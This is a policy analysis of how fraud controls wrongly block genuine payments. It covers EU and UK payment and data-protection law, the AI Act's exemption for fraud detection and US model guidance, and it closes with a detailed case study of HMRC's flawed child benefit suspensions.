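The regulator's public dashboard has charts for refunds, speed, claims and customer caution, but none for genuine payments that banks stopped. Similarly, the EU's proposed law would require fraud statistics to include refunds that banks paid and refused, but it does not list wrong blocks among the required figures. The European Banking Authority, which will write the detailed reporting standards, could ask for these figures too. Without them, lawmakers will see the benefit of stricter liability but not how often it leads banks to block honest customers' payments.

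### The EU Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace its payment rules with a Payment Services Regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee then backed the regulation by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026). If the regulation is published in early 2027, its main fraud rules would start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

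The April 2026 compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the payer's bank to monitor a payment for fraud before making it, and the recipient's bank to do so before releasing the money to its customer. A bank that fails to monitor a payment is liable for the payer's loss. If the payer's bank can't show the payer that both banks monitored the payment, it must refund the amount.

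The payer's bank must also suspend a payment when it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. If it had such reasons and didn't suspend it, the payer bears none of the loss, unless the payer acted fraudulently. The bank has to prove that it met its duty. Neither an unusual payment nor a mismatch between the recipient's name and account number is enough by itself to justify suspicion.

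Unlike a fixed share of each loss, this liability depends on how suspicious the bank should have been. Suppose a £1,000 transfer has a 5% chance of being fraudulent and a wrong refusal costs the bank £20. On average, refusing the transfer costs £19. Approving it costs an average of £50 if a court would decide that the bank had good reason to suspect fraud, and nothing if the court would not and no other refund rule applied. The bank therefore saves money on average by refusing whenever it thinks the chance of such a ruling is above 38%. Until courts settle how high a fraud score justifies suspicion, a cautious bank may refuse payments it could lawfully have made.

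Under the April text, the recipient's bank may return the money if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, but it is required to return it only if those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". This higher standard gives some protection to merchants who receive a genuine but odd-looking payment. The rule is less strict than the one described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a press release from November 2025, which stated that the bank would have to freeze any transaction it found suspicious.

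Another part of the regulation entitles consumers to a refund when a criminal impersonates their bank through a channel that appears to be the bank's, such as a text message in its name. The Paypers notes that this right doesn't cover investment scams, romance scams or criminals who pose as police officers. Those victims could still recover their money if their bank failed to monitor the payment or ignored good reasons for suspicion.

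| | UK scam refunds | EU refunds for bank impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Scams covered | Most scams that use bank transfers within the UK | Impersonation of the consumer's own bank |
| Maximum refund | £85,000 | Full amount |
| Excess | Up to £100 | None |
| Who pays | Sending and receiving banks, half each | The consumer's bank, which can recover costs from another firm at fault |
| Time limit for the bank | Usually five business days, and up to 35 | 15 business days after it receives notice and the police report |
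| Main exceptions | Customer's fraud or gross negligence | Customer's fraud or gross negligence |

The UK rules therefore cover more kinds of scam, while the EU right gives fuller protection against one kind. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it may also have to compensate the bank. That would reduce the bank's cost of a missed fraud, but it probably wouldn't change the bank's threshold much, because the bank can't count on recovering the money when it decides whether to block a payment.

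### The duty to carry out a valid payment

Under English law, a bank generally breaks its contract if it refuses a customer's valid order without a legal or contractual reason. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), criminals had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates, and she argued that Barclays should have refused to make the payments. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear order and does not have to question whether the payment is wise. It allowed her to pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

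*Philipp* is also evidence that the law does not always make banks pay for missed fraud. The current refund scheme would not cover Mrs Philipp's transfers either, because the money went abroad.

The duty can lead to compensation for a customer whose payment the bank wrongly refuses. In *Kpohraror v Woolwich Building Society* (1996), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £5,550 to a man whose cheque the building society had refused by mistake, although it corrected the error quickly. But the customer has to bring a claim and will normally need evidence of any larger loss, and few people would sue over something as small as a missed train. Banks also write contracts that let them refuse payments they suspect are fraudulent, which narrows the duty.

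The EU regulation would similarly forbid a bank to refuse an authorised payment that meets the terms of the contract, unless the law provides otherwise. The rule that the bank must prove its compliance appears to cover both this ban and the duty to suspend suspicious payments. If so, a bank accused of a wrongful refusal would have to show that it had good reason to be suspicious. This burden of proof is the strongest evidence in the regulation against the claim that customers get only procedural protections.

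However, the regulation treats a refused order as if the bank had never received it, so its compensation rules for late or failed payments don't apply. A customer who wants compensation for a wrong refusal has to rely on national contract law, whereas a victim of bank impersonation has a right to get the full amount back within a fixed time.

The same is broadly true of the UK's rules on delayed payments, which make the bank liable for interest and charges but not for wider losses. Bank of America made large payments to customers it had wrongly locked out because an American regulator ordered it to under a general ban on unfair practices, not because a rule set fixed compensation for wrong blocks.

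### Notice, reasons and reviews

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank that refuses a payment must tell the customer, give its reasons if possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. If it blocks a card on suspicion of fraud, it must normally give its reasons before the block or immediately afterwards, and unblock or replace the card once those reasons no longer apply.

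The EU regulation would make these duties more demanding. When a bank suspends a payment, it would have to tell the payer enough to understand the risk it has identified, and make reasonable efforts to contact them. If it then refuses the payment, it would have to give specific reasons and explain any procedure for correcting the decision. It could not charge a fee for refusing a payment it suspects is fraudulent.

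The bank would have to review a block on a card or other payment instrument within two business days. Customers who want the block lifted would have free access to human support, at least during business hours. These rules would reduce the harm of a wrong block by shortening it, but the two-day review does not expressly cover a freeze on the whole account, where a deadline would matter most. A bank that met the deadline would also owe the customer nothing extra under the regulation, even if the block had been wrong from the start.

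Another safeguard would impose a four-hour delay when anyone, honest customer or criminal, raises a spending limit remotely. Customers could opt out of future delays, but the opt-out would also take four hours to take effect. The delay would give a scam victim time to reconsider without any model having to identify the scam, but it would also hold up a customer who needs to pay a large deposit that afternoon.

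A bank can explain a suspicion of card fraud more freely than a suspicion of money laundering. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff can commit an offence by revealing that the bank has reported a customer, if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. If the bank asks the National Crime Agency for permission to make a payment, it may wait seven working days for an answer, and another 31 days if the agency refuses. During that time, an honest customer may be unable to find out what evidence the bank needs.

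In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank* (2012), a customer claimed losses of more than $300 million after the bank delayed several transfers and would not explain why. The High Court rejected the claim because staff had genuinely suspected money laundering. It also held that the bank did not have to give the customer information that might reveal its suspicion. Secrecy is reasonable when a warning would help a criminal move the money, but it leaves customers with the weakest right to reasons in cases where they may have the most to lose. EU money-laundering law has a similar ban on disclosure, which the new regulation keeps.

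### When a person has to take part

Payment law mostly gives customers access to a person after a block. Data protection law and the EU AI Act address human involvement more directly. The table compares how these laws treat a declined contactless payment and a frozen account.

| Law | Declined contactless payment | Frozen account | When a person must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Usually not a significant effect | Very likely a significant effect | Before the decision, unless an exception applies |
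| UK rules under the 2025 Act | Usually not a significant effect | Very likely a significant effect | Afterwards, if the customer asks |
| EU AI Act | Fraud detection is not high-risk | Fraud detection is not high-risk | No duty for fraud detection |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Guidance from EU data protection authorities adds that an effect is more likely to be significant if it lasts a long time or affects someone's finances. Both factors probably apply to a frozen account that holds someone's wages, but usually neither applies to a declined tap at a supermarket, since the customer can try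 another card. Cases between these two are harder to classify, such as a declined payment for a flight that sells out an hour later.

If a decision would significantly affect a customer, a person must by default take part before it is made. This does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or if the customer has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person has to intervene only after the decision, and only if the customer asks. The customer can also give their own view and challenge the decision.

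A bank may find it easy to show that automation is necessary for a card payment it must approve or decline in under a second, but it is harder to show this for a freeze that lasts a week. Software might have to stop the money immediately, but a member of staff could review the account later that day. The bank could therefore treat the first few hours as an emergency hold and require a person to approve any longer freeze.

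The GDPR's exception for automated decisions authorised by law could become more important under the Payment Services Regulation. For an instant transfer, the bank has ten seconds from receiving the order to notify the payer of a refusal, and it does not have to ask the payer for more information first. No analyst could investigate in that time. The GDPR's introductory text includes fraud monitoring among the purposes a law may authorise, so the regulation may well count as such a law for these refusals. The regulation gives much less support for a long automated account freeze, which has no ten-second deadline.

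Payments can also reveal sensitive data, such as a customer's health, religion or politics. Article 22 allows significant automated decisions that use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Nonnemann (2026) points out in *New EU payment rules could expand fraud monitoring* that the new regulation would expressly let payment firms process sensitive data where necessary. It is less clear whether that permission is enough for a fully automated freeze.

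### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

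*SCHUFA* could affect fraud scores that a card network supplies to banks. If a bank freezes nearly every account with a network score above 900, the network might be making an automated decision under Article 22, even though the bank carries out the freeze. The argument is weaker if the bank combines the score with its own evidence, or uses the score only to decline single purchases. *SCHUFA* concerned credit, so a court would still have to decide how far its reasoning applies to fraud.

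The judgment also weakens the argument that any human approval takes a decision outside Article 22. An analyst who has two minutes per case and follows the score almost every time may not be making a real decision. A high rate of agreement would not prove this by itself, but the bank's records of what analysts checked and learned could help settle it.

Customers can also ask how a company reached an automated decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually used. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A bank might therefore have to tell a customer that a new phone and a transfer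 to a new payee led to the freeze, without having to disclose its model's formula.

### The UK's newer rules

The UK used to have almost the same Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with more permissive rules, which took effect in February 2026. A bank can now make significant decisions by software alone on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, but it must tell customers about these decisions and let them give their view, obtain human intervention and challenge the result. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

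The change makes it easier to freeze an account automatically, but customers keep the right to a human review. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so the rules still apply if an analyst clicks "confirm" without considering the case. Ministers can specify in later regulations what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

The Act also created a simpler legal ground for using personal data to prevent crime, but a bank cannot rely on it for a significant decision made by software alone. The bank needs another ground, such as its ordinary legitimate interests, which requires it to weigh its purpose against the customer's interests. For account freezes, it should consider how long a wrong freeze lasts and whether the customer can reach other money.

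A right to human review on request helps only if customers use it and reviewers can act quickly. If the invented bank wrongly froze 200 accounts and only 50 customers asked for a review, the other 150 would gain nothing from the right. If a review took ten days, even the 50 would go without their money for that time. Requiring human approval before a freeze would protect all 200, but it could give thieves time to empty other accounts. A short automatic hold with a compulsory human review the same day would deal with both problems better than review on request.

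### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. This category includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. Under the Act, a bank's loan-scoring model therefore needs oversight by trained people with the authority to intervene, but its fraud model does not. The Act also lets people affected by a high-risk credit decision ask for an explanation.

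There are good reasons for the exception. Fraud controls protect the customers they inconvenience, and most decisions affect a single payment. Criminals change their methods quickly, so extra paperwork before each major update could leave a bank using an outdated model. Detailed disclosure might also help criminals avoid detection. Payment and data protection law already apply to these systems, and a third set of duties might do little for a customer who can unblock a card with one tap in an app.

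The objection is that the exception depends on the system's purpose rather than on what the bank does with its output, which determines the harm. Someone refused a loan can apply elsewhere, but someone whose only account is frozen may be unable to pay for food. The need for speed is also a weaker defence than it appears. The Act's general oversight rules require people to be able to monitor a high-risk system, override its output and stop it, but they don't require a person to approve every decision, so a bank could comply through system-level oversight without delaying any card payments.

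The exception is therefore reasonable for declined purchases but hard to justify for long account freezes. To cover those freezes, lawmakers would need to add a high-risk category for systems that cut people off from their accounts, and they could leave out single declined payments. Deleting the exception would not be enough, because a model that detects stolen cards doesn't assess creditworthiness and would probably still fall outside the existing high-risk category.

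The Act already treats public benefits differently. Its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, including decisions to reduce or withdraw them, and that entry has no exception for fraud detection. A benefits agency's model could therefore be high-risk if it leads the agency to suspend a claimant's payments, while a bank's fraud model that freezes the account holding those payments would not be.

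## Changing and stopping a model that acts without approval

The case for letting software act alone also depends on someone with authority watching the results and being able to change or stop the model. The EU AI Act doesn't require this for fraud detection, so it is largely left to each organisation. Weak oversight can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for about 14,400 eligible families after staff dropped an important check without asking anyone senior.

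### An owner, limits and trials

A bank should name one senior manager as the model's owner, who answers for wrong blocks as well as fraud losses. The owner must also be able to get the model stopped, which may be difficult if the only people who know how are engineers without permission to do it. The bank can test this with a drill in which the owner orders a stop on a Sunday night and someone times how long the blocks continue. If stopping the model takes three hours, the invented bank will wrongly block about 250 more payments at its normal rate, and far more if a fault has multiplied the errors.

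The owner needs written limits on both wrong blocks and missed fraud, because staff could meet the first limit alone by blocking almost nothing and the second alone by blocking almost everything. At threshold A, where the false positive rate is 0.2% and recall is 70%, the invented bank might allow a false positive rate of up to 0.25% and require recall of at least 65%. One day's random release only narrows recall to between 62% and 75%, so the bank would need several days of results to check the recall limit. It should also limit how long a wrong block lasts, because a one-minute block and a one-month freeze count equally in the false positive rate.

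Before launch, the bank can run the new model in shadow mode, where the new model scores live payments while the old one keeps making the decisions. Some payments that the new model would have blocked then go through, and the bank learns which ones customers dispute. This lets the bank count many of the new model's wrong blocks before they affect any customer. It can't do this for payments that the old model blocks. The bank also has to test the messages, phone lines and staff that customers will rely on to get a block lifted.

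### Approving changes and starting small

The owner should approve changes to thresholds, responses and staffing as well as to the model's code. Lowering the threshold, freezing accounts at a score that used to trigger only a challenge, or replacing experienced investigators with new staff can do more harm than retraining the model. Each proposal should estimate how many more genuine payments the bank would block and how many more frauds it would catch, and someone who didn't write the proposal should check the estimate. Fraud can change within hours, so analysts need a way to add an emergency rule without waiting for a meeting. The bank could make these rules expire after 24 hours unless the owner renews them.

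A new model should start with a cap on how many customers it can affect. If the invented bank allows 100 blocks a day, even a fault that makes every block wrong affects only 100 payments a day. The cap should stay until the bank knows how the early cases turned out. Raising it after two quiet weeks is risky if customers take a month to prove that the bank was wrong.

### An alarm for wrong blocks

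The invented bank wrongly blocks 1,998 customers each day. Suppose half of them use an identity check in its app to confirm within an hour that the payment was theirs. The bank would then receive an average of about 42 confirmations an hour. If they arrive independently, the hourly count has a standard deviation of √42, or about 6.5, so the bank could set its alarm three standard deviations above the average, at 61.

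| Confirmed wrong blocks in an hour | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| More than 61 | Analyst on duty, within 15 minutes | Find the cause and suspend any single rule responsible |
| More than 84, or more than 61 for three hours running | Fraud manager on call, within 30 minutes | Replace the affected blocks with challenges |
| More than 210 | Software, at once | Return to the previous version and call the owner, who decides when to restart |

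The alarm has the same trade-off as the model. Set at 61, it would go off by chance once or twice a month. Lowering it to 55 would catch smaller faults, but the alarm would then go off by chance about every other day, and analysts might start to ignore it. The bank should also compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, because payments rise and fall during the day.

An alarm for missed fraud would be much slower than one for wrong blocks, because customers can take a week or more to notice a theft. So a manager who raises the threshold for blocking will see complaints about wrong blocks fall well before reports of fraud rise, and may conclude too early that the change has worked.

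Managers also need a fallback, or they will hesitate to stop a faulty model. If the invented bank switches its model off and approves everything, another 700 frauds go through each day. If each costs £500, the daily loss is £350,000. If the bank challenges the same payments instead, and challenges stop 80% of fraud, 140 of those frauds go through and the loss falls to £70,000.

A stopping rule states which results will end the model's use without approval and what evidence the bank needs before restarting it. The bank should agree the rule before launch, because the people who launched a model have a reason to wait for more figures instead of stopping it.

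### The American guidance on models

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on how banks should manage models, which dated from 2011. The new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers many of the same controls. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

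The guidance describes validation as a check on whether a model works as expected and where it is unreliable. Validators examine the model's design, data and assumptions, and compare its output with what later happened. For a fraud model, that comparison requires evidence about blocked payments, which can come from releasing some of them at random. Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the regulators expect the bank to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

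Monitoring continues after launch because customers, products and markets change. If results move outside the limits the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The regulators let each bank decide the limits and how often to check, and they don't specify when it must stop using a model.

They also call for "effective challenge", in which experts criticise the model and get it changed where necessary. These experts need technical knowledge, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A junior analyst who spots a serious flaw but can't delay the launch lacks that standing. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, so a bank that relies on a card network's fraud score should check how well the score works on the bank's own payments, even if the network keeps the formula secret.

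Much of this continues the 2011 guidance, which also called for validation, monitoring and effective challenge. But under the 2011 guidance banks were expected to review each model at least once a year, while the new guidance sets no fixed interval. The new guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method, a word missing from the 2011 definition. The regulators say they want banks to match their controls to the risk. That approach is sensible for a minor forecasting tool, but it gives a bank more discretion to decide that a fraud model needs little scrutiny.

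The guidance has other limits as a protection for customers. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", but a customer's missed train costs the bank almost nothing. It also excludes simple rule-based processes, so it probably wouldn't have covered Bank of America's filter, despite the harm the filter did.

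Generative and agentic AI are also outside the guidance, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". An ordinary machine-learning model that scores payments is still covered. If a bank gave an AI agent the job of investigating alerts and freezing accounts, the guidance would apply to the model that produced the alerts but not to the agent. The regulators expect the bank to decide on controls for the agent through its general risk management. The agent would therefore be subject to less specific guidance than the model, even though it may be able to do more before anyone notices a mistake.

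### Matching child benefit claims with flight records

HMRC's child benefit scheme is a good test of these controls because the details are public. It used data matching rather than a learned model, and HMRC says staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. The case shows what can happen when nobody is responsible for a system. It also suggests that human approval adds little if the reviewer has no information beyond the data match.

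HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but many don't have to confirm this again until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC used travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to try to find these families.

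In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew the match was a weak signal. Airlines supply passenger details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The pilot also used only flight records, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

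Experienced staff therefore checked HMRC's payroll records before contacting anyone. If a claimant still seemed to have a job in the UK, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. This check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments for the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence. It eventually judged 61% of them ineligible. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments, and that the full scheme would save £14 for every £1 it cost.

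### What changed before the rollout

At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the process. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff and considered the check too complicated for them. Staff at the workshop also approved a longer form for people who had travelled to most European countries. The form had 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot, and HMRC did not test it.

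The rollout also looked for absences over the previous five years instead of the pilot's 12 months, an important change that nobody had planned. HMRC discovered this only after launch because the proportion of claimants who matched was similar to the pilot's. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question parents about time abroad before their child was born.

The rollout began slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries in its first seven weeks. But about 1,750 of those were still active when HMRC began to scale up in mid-September, so it knew the outcome of only about 250. By the end of October it had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one.

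The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family that the match flagged because they had booked a flight. Their child had a seizure at the departure gate, and they never boarded.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
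| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The figure for the pilot's payroll check is 13% here, not 12%, because the National Audit Office left out 79 cases that HMRC had removed for other reasons.

Moving the payroll check does not by itself explain why the share of ineligible claimants fell from 54% to 38%, because both columns include the people the check removed. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let people confirm eligibility by phone without documents, which may have let some ineligible claimants through. The five-year period may also have produced weaker matches, and the figures don't separate these causes.

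If HMRC had run even the simplified payroll check first, it would have avoided 5,327 wrong suspensions, or about 38% of the total. The other 8,829 eligible families would still have lost their payments for a time, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries.

### Why press figures differ

The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported in November 2025 that about 15% of the claimants had been confirmed as eligible by the end of October. Most cases were still open then, so the other 85% were not necessarily ineligible. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* put the confirmed share at 63% at the end of November and 71% at the end of December. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, similarly reported that HMRC had restored payments to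 almost three-quarters of the claimants.

HMRC later found that its early figures wrongly included people it had checked but never opened an enquiry into, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave corrected figures in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
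|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| End of December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

HMRC closed the eligible cases first because a payroll record or a phone call could settle them quickly. In December, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, so the match looked almost useless, but two months later the figure was 41%. A stopping rule based on all closed cases could have misled HMRC. It would be better to compare groups of cases after the same waiting time, such as 90 days after HMRC opened them.

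The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* also gives a low figure, saying that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants. That fits the 8,829 in the office's report but leaves out the 5,327 claimants who also lost their payments before the payroll check cleared them.

The latest figures may still count some eligible families as ineligible, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply to its letter, and some of them may have missed it. The number judged ineligible has fallen by about 300 since February as claimants have asked HMRC to reconsider.

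### Nobody owned the rollout

HMRC's internal auditors found in December 2025 that the scheme had no senior responsible owner and no committee to approve the move from pilot to normal operation. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff had felt empowered to make the changes themselves. They did not formally assess the risks or ask HMRC's customer service specialists to help design the letters.

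A cross-government board had approved the use of the travel data, but its job was to check whether sharing the data was lawful and proportionate. HMRC was not required to report later changes to its own process, and it did not tell the board about the planned changes before final approval in July 2025. The board therefore based its approval on a pilot that differed from the rollout in important ways. It says it would expect departments to tell it about major changes, and it now asks about them every year.

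HMRC had considered the effect on eligible families, but it expected to affect less than 1% of all recipients and to cause them only a small administrative burden. It was right about the numbers, since 14,400 families is about 0.2% of the total. Like the invented bank's false positive rate, that percentage gives little information about the people who were flagged, three in five of whom were eligible. During the rollout, Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks* quoted HMRC as saying that the suspensions affected 0.34% of claimants and that it was confident most were correct.

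HMRC tracked ineligible claims and money saved but had no target for how it treated claimants. The closest thing it had to a warning sign was the number of phone calls. The calls it handled rose from the equivalent of 4% of active cases in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. HMRC recognised in mid-October that it had to act, but the following week was its busiest, with 5,240 new enquiries.

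If HMRC had agreed to pause new suspensions whenever calls stayed above 10% of active cases for two weeks, it would have paused on 12 October and avoided about 10,200 suspensions, including roughly 6,000 of eligible families. The right threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and calls had come close to 10% in August, when there were few cases. But even under a less well-chosen rule, someone would have had to decide whether to continue.

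An alarm based on overall figures could still have missed the worst-affected group. People in Northern Ireland often fly abroad from Belfast but return through Dublin and cross the land border, which leaves no record of their return. Of the 826 claimants HMRC investigated there, 744 (90%) were eligible. They made up only 3% of all cases, so HMRC would have needed separate figures for Northern Ireland to notice the problem.

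### The repairs

HMRC made its main fixes within two to four weeks after the problems emerged. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, and used that check to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November. Other claimants could confirm their eligibility by phone or take an extra four weeks to reply. HMRC apologised and backdated the payments it restored.

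The quick response probably shortened many suspensions, but HMRC can't say by how much because it has no figures for the average time it took to restore a payment. According to Marks's figures, HMRC had cleared 12,800 eligible claimants by the end of December, and the other 1,600 or so had to wait until 2026.

The speed of the repairs also weakens HMRC's original reason for dropping the check, which was that it considered temporary staff unable to carry it out. HMRC trained them to do a simpler version within weeks. Marks had earlier described removing the check as "streamlining", according to Dunton (2025), in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*.

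### £60 million saved and £3,200 paid

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. That averages about £63 per claimant, or 22p for each of the 14,400 eligible families.

The £60 million is a gross estimate that does not subtract the cost of running or repairing the scheme. The compensation is an even worse measure of harm, because HMRC paid only people who could show financial loss or distress under its complaints policy. A parent who borrowed money for food, spent two days collecting bank statements and never complained adds nothing to the total. People who have just answered 73 questions to get their money back may not want to fill in a complaint form, so low compensation and few complaints may be poor evidence for HMRC's claim that claimants' experience was not so bad.

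If each wrong suspension cost a family £20, the figure used earlier for a wrongly blocked payment, the total harm would be £288,000, or 90 times the compensation paid. The harm would have to reach about £4,200 per family to equal the £60 million, so the scheme probably saved much more than it cost. That doesn't justify suspending payments without warning, because HMRC could have made most of the savings by asking families first.

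At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for another month at that rate while HMRC waited for replies would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the savings. That is about £125 for each of the 14,400 eligible families, so suspending payments first was worthwhile only if the sudden loss of income did less than £125 of harm to the average eligible family. That threshold is lower if HMRC can recover some of the overpayments.

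HMRC also suspended payments first because it expected this to prompt claimants to get in touch, according to an internal report quoted by The Detail. But a letter warning that payments will stop in a month gives people a similar reason to reply.

### The restart in March 2026

Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to reply before it suspends their payments. If they don't reply, it suspends the payments and gives them another month before making a decision. The payroll check again comes first, and the match includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys. HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. It has also shortened the forms, and a committee led by directors now oversees the work.

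HMRC restarted with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked every one. It raised the number to 100 a week in the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, roughly twice as many as those rates would produce, so it must have increased the pace again.

Marks reports that almost half of the 650 cases closed by then were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, and that HMRC has moved the scheme back to normal operation. This evidence is encouraging but early. HMRC had closed only about one case in six, and in the first rollout the share of ineligible cases changed greatly as the slower ones closed.

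Parliament has not finished examining the case. The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry page, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), invited evidence until 3 July and listed no hearings in late June. The committee's chair described the rollout as poorly managed, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026), but the committee appears to have published no findings on the case. In an earlier report on government data and fraud, it criticised departments for saying too little about their algorithms. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports that only 11 of the 125 entries in the government's public register of algorithms mentioned fraud.

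HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast over five years. To make up some of the difference, it is considering a longer look-back period, which it previously used unintentionally. It says it would exclude absences that ended before the child benefit award began and avoid investigating anyone twice for the same absence. Marks's letter does not mention a new pilot for the longer period, although the first rollout gave HMRC good reason to run one.
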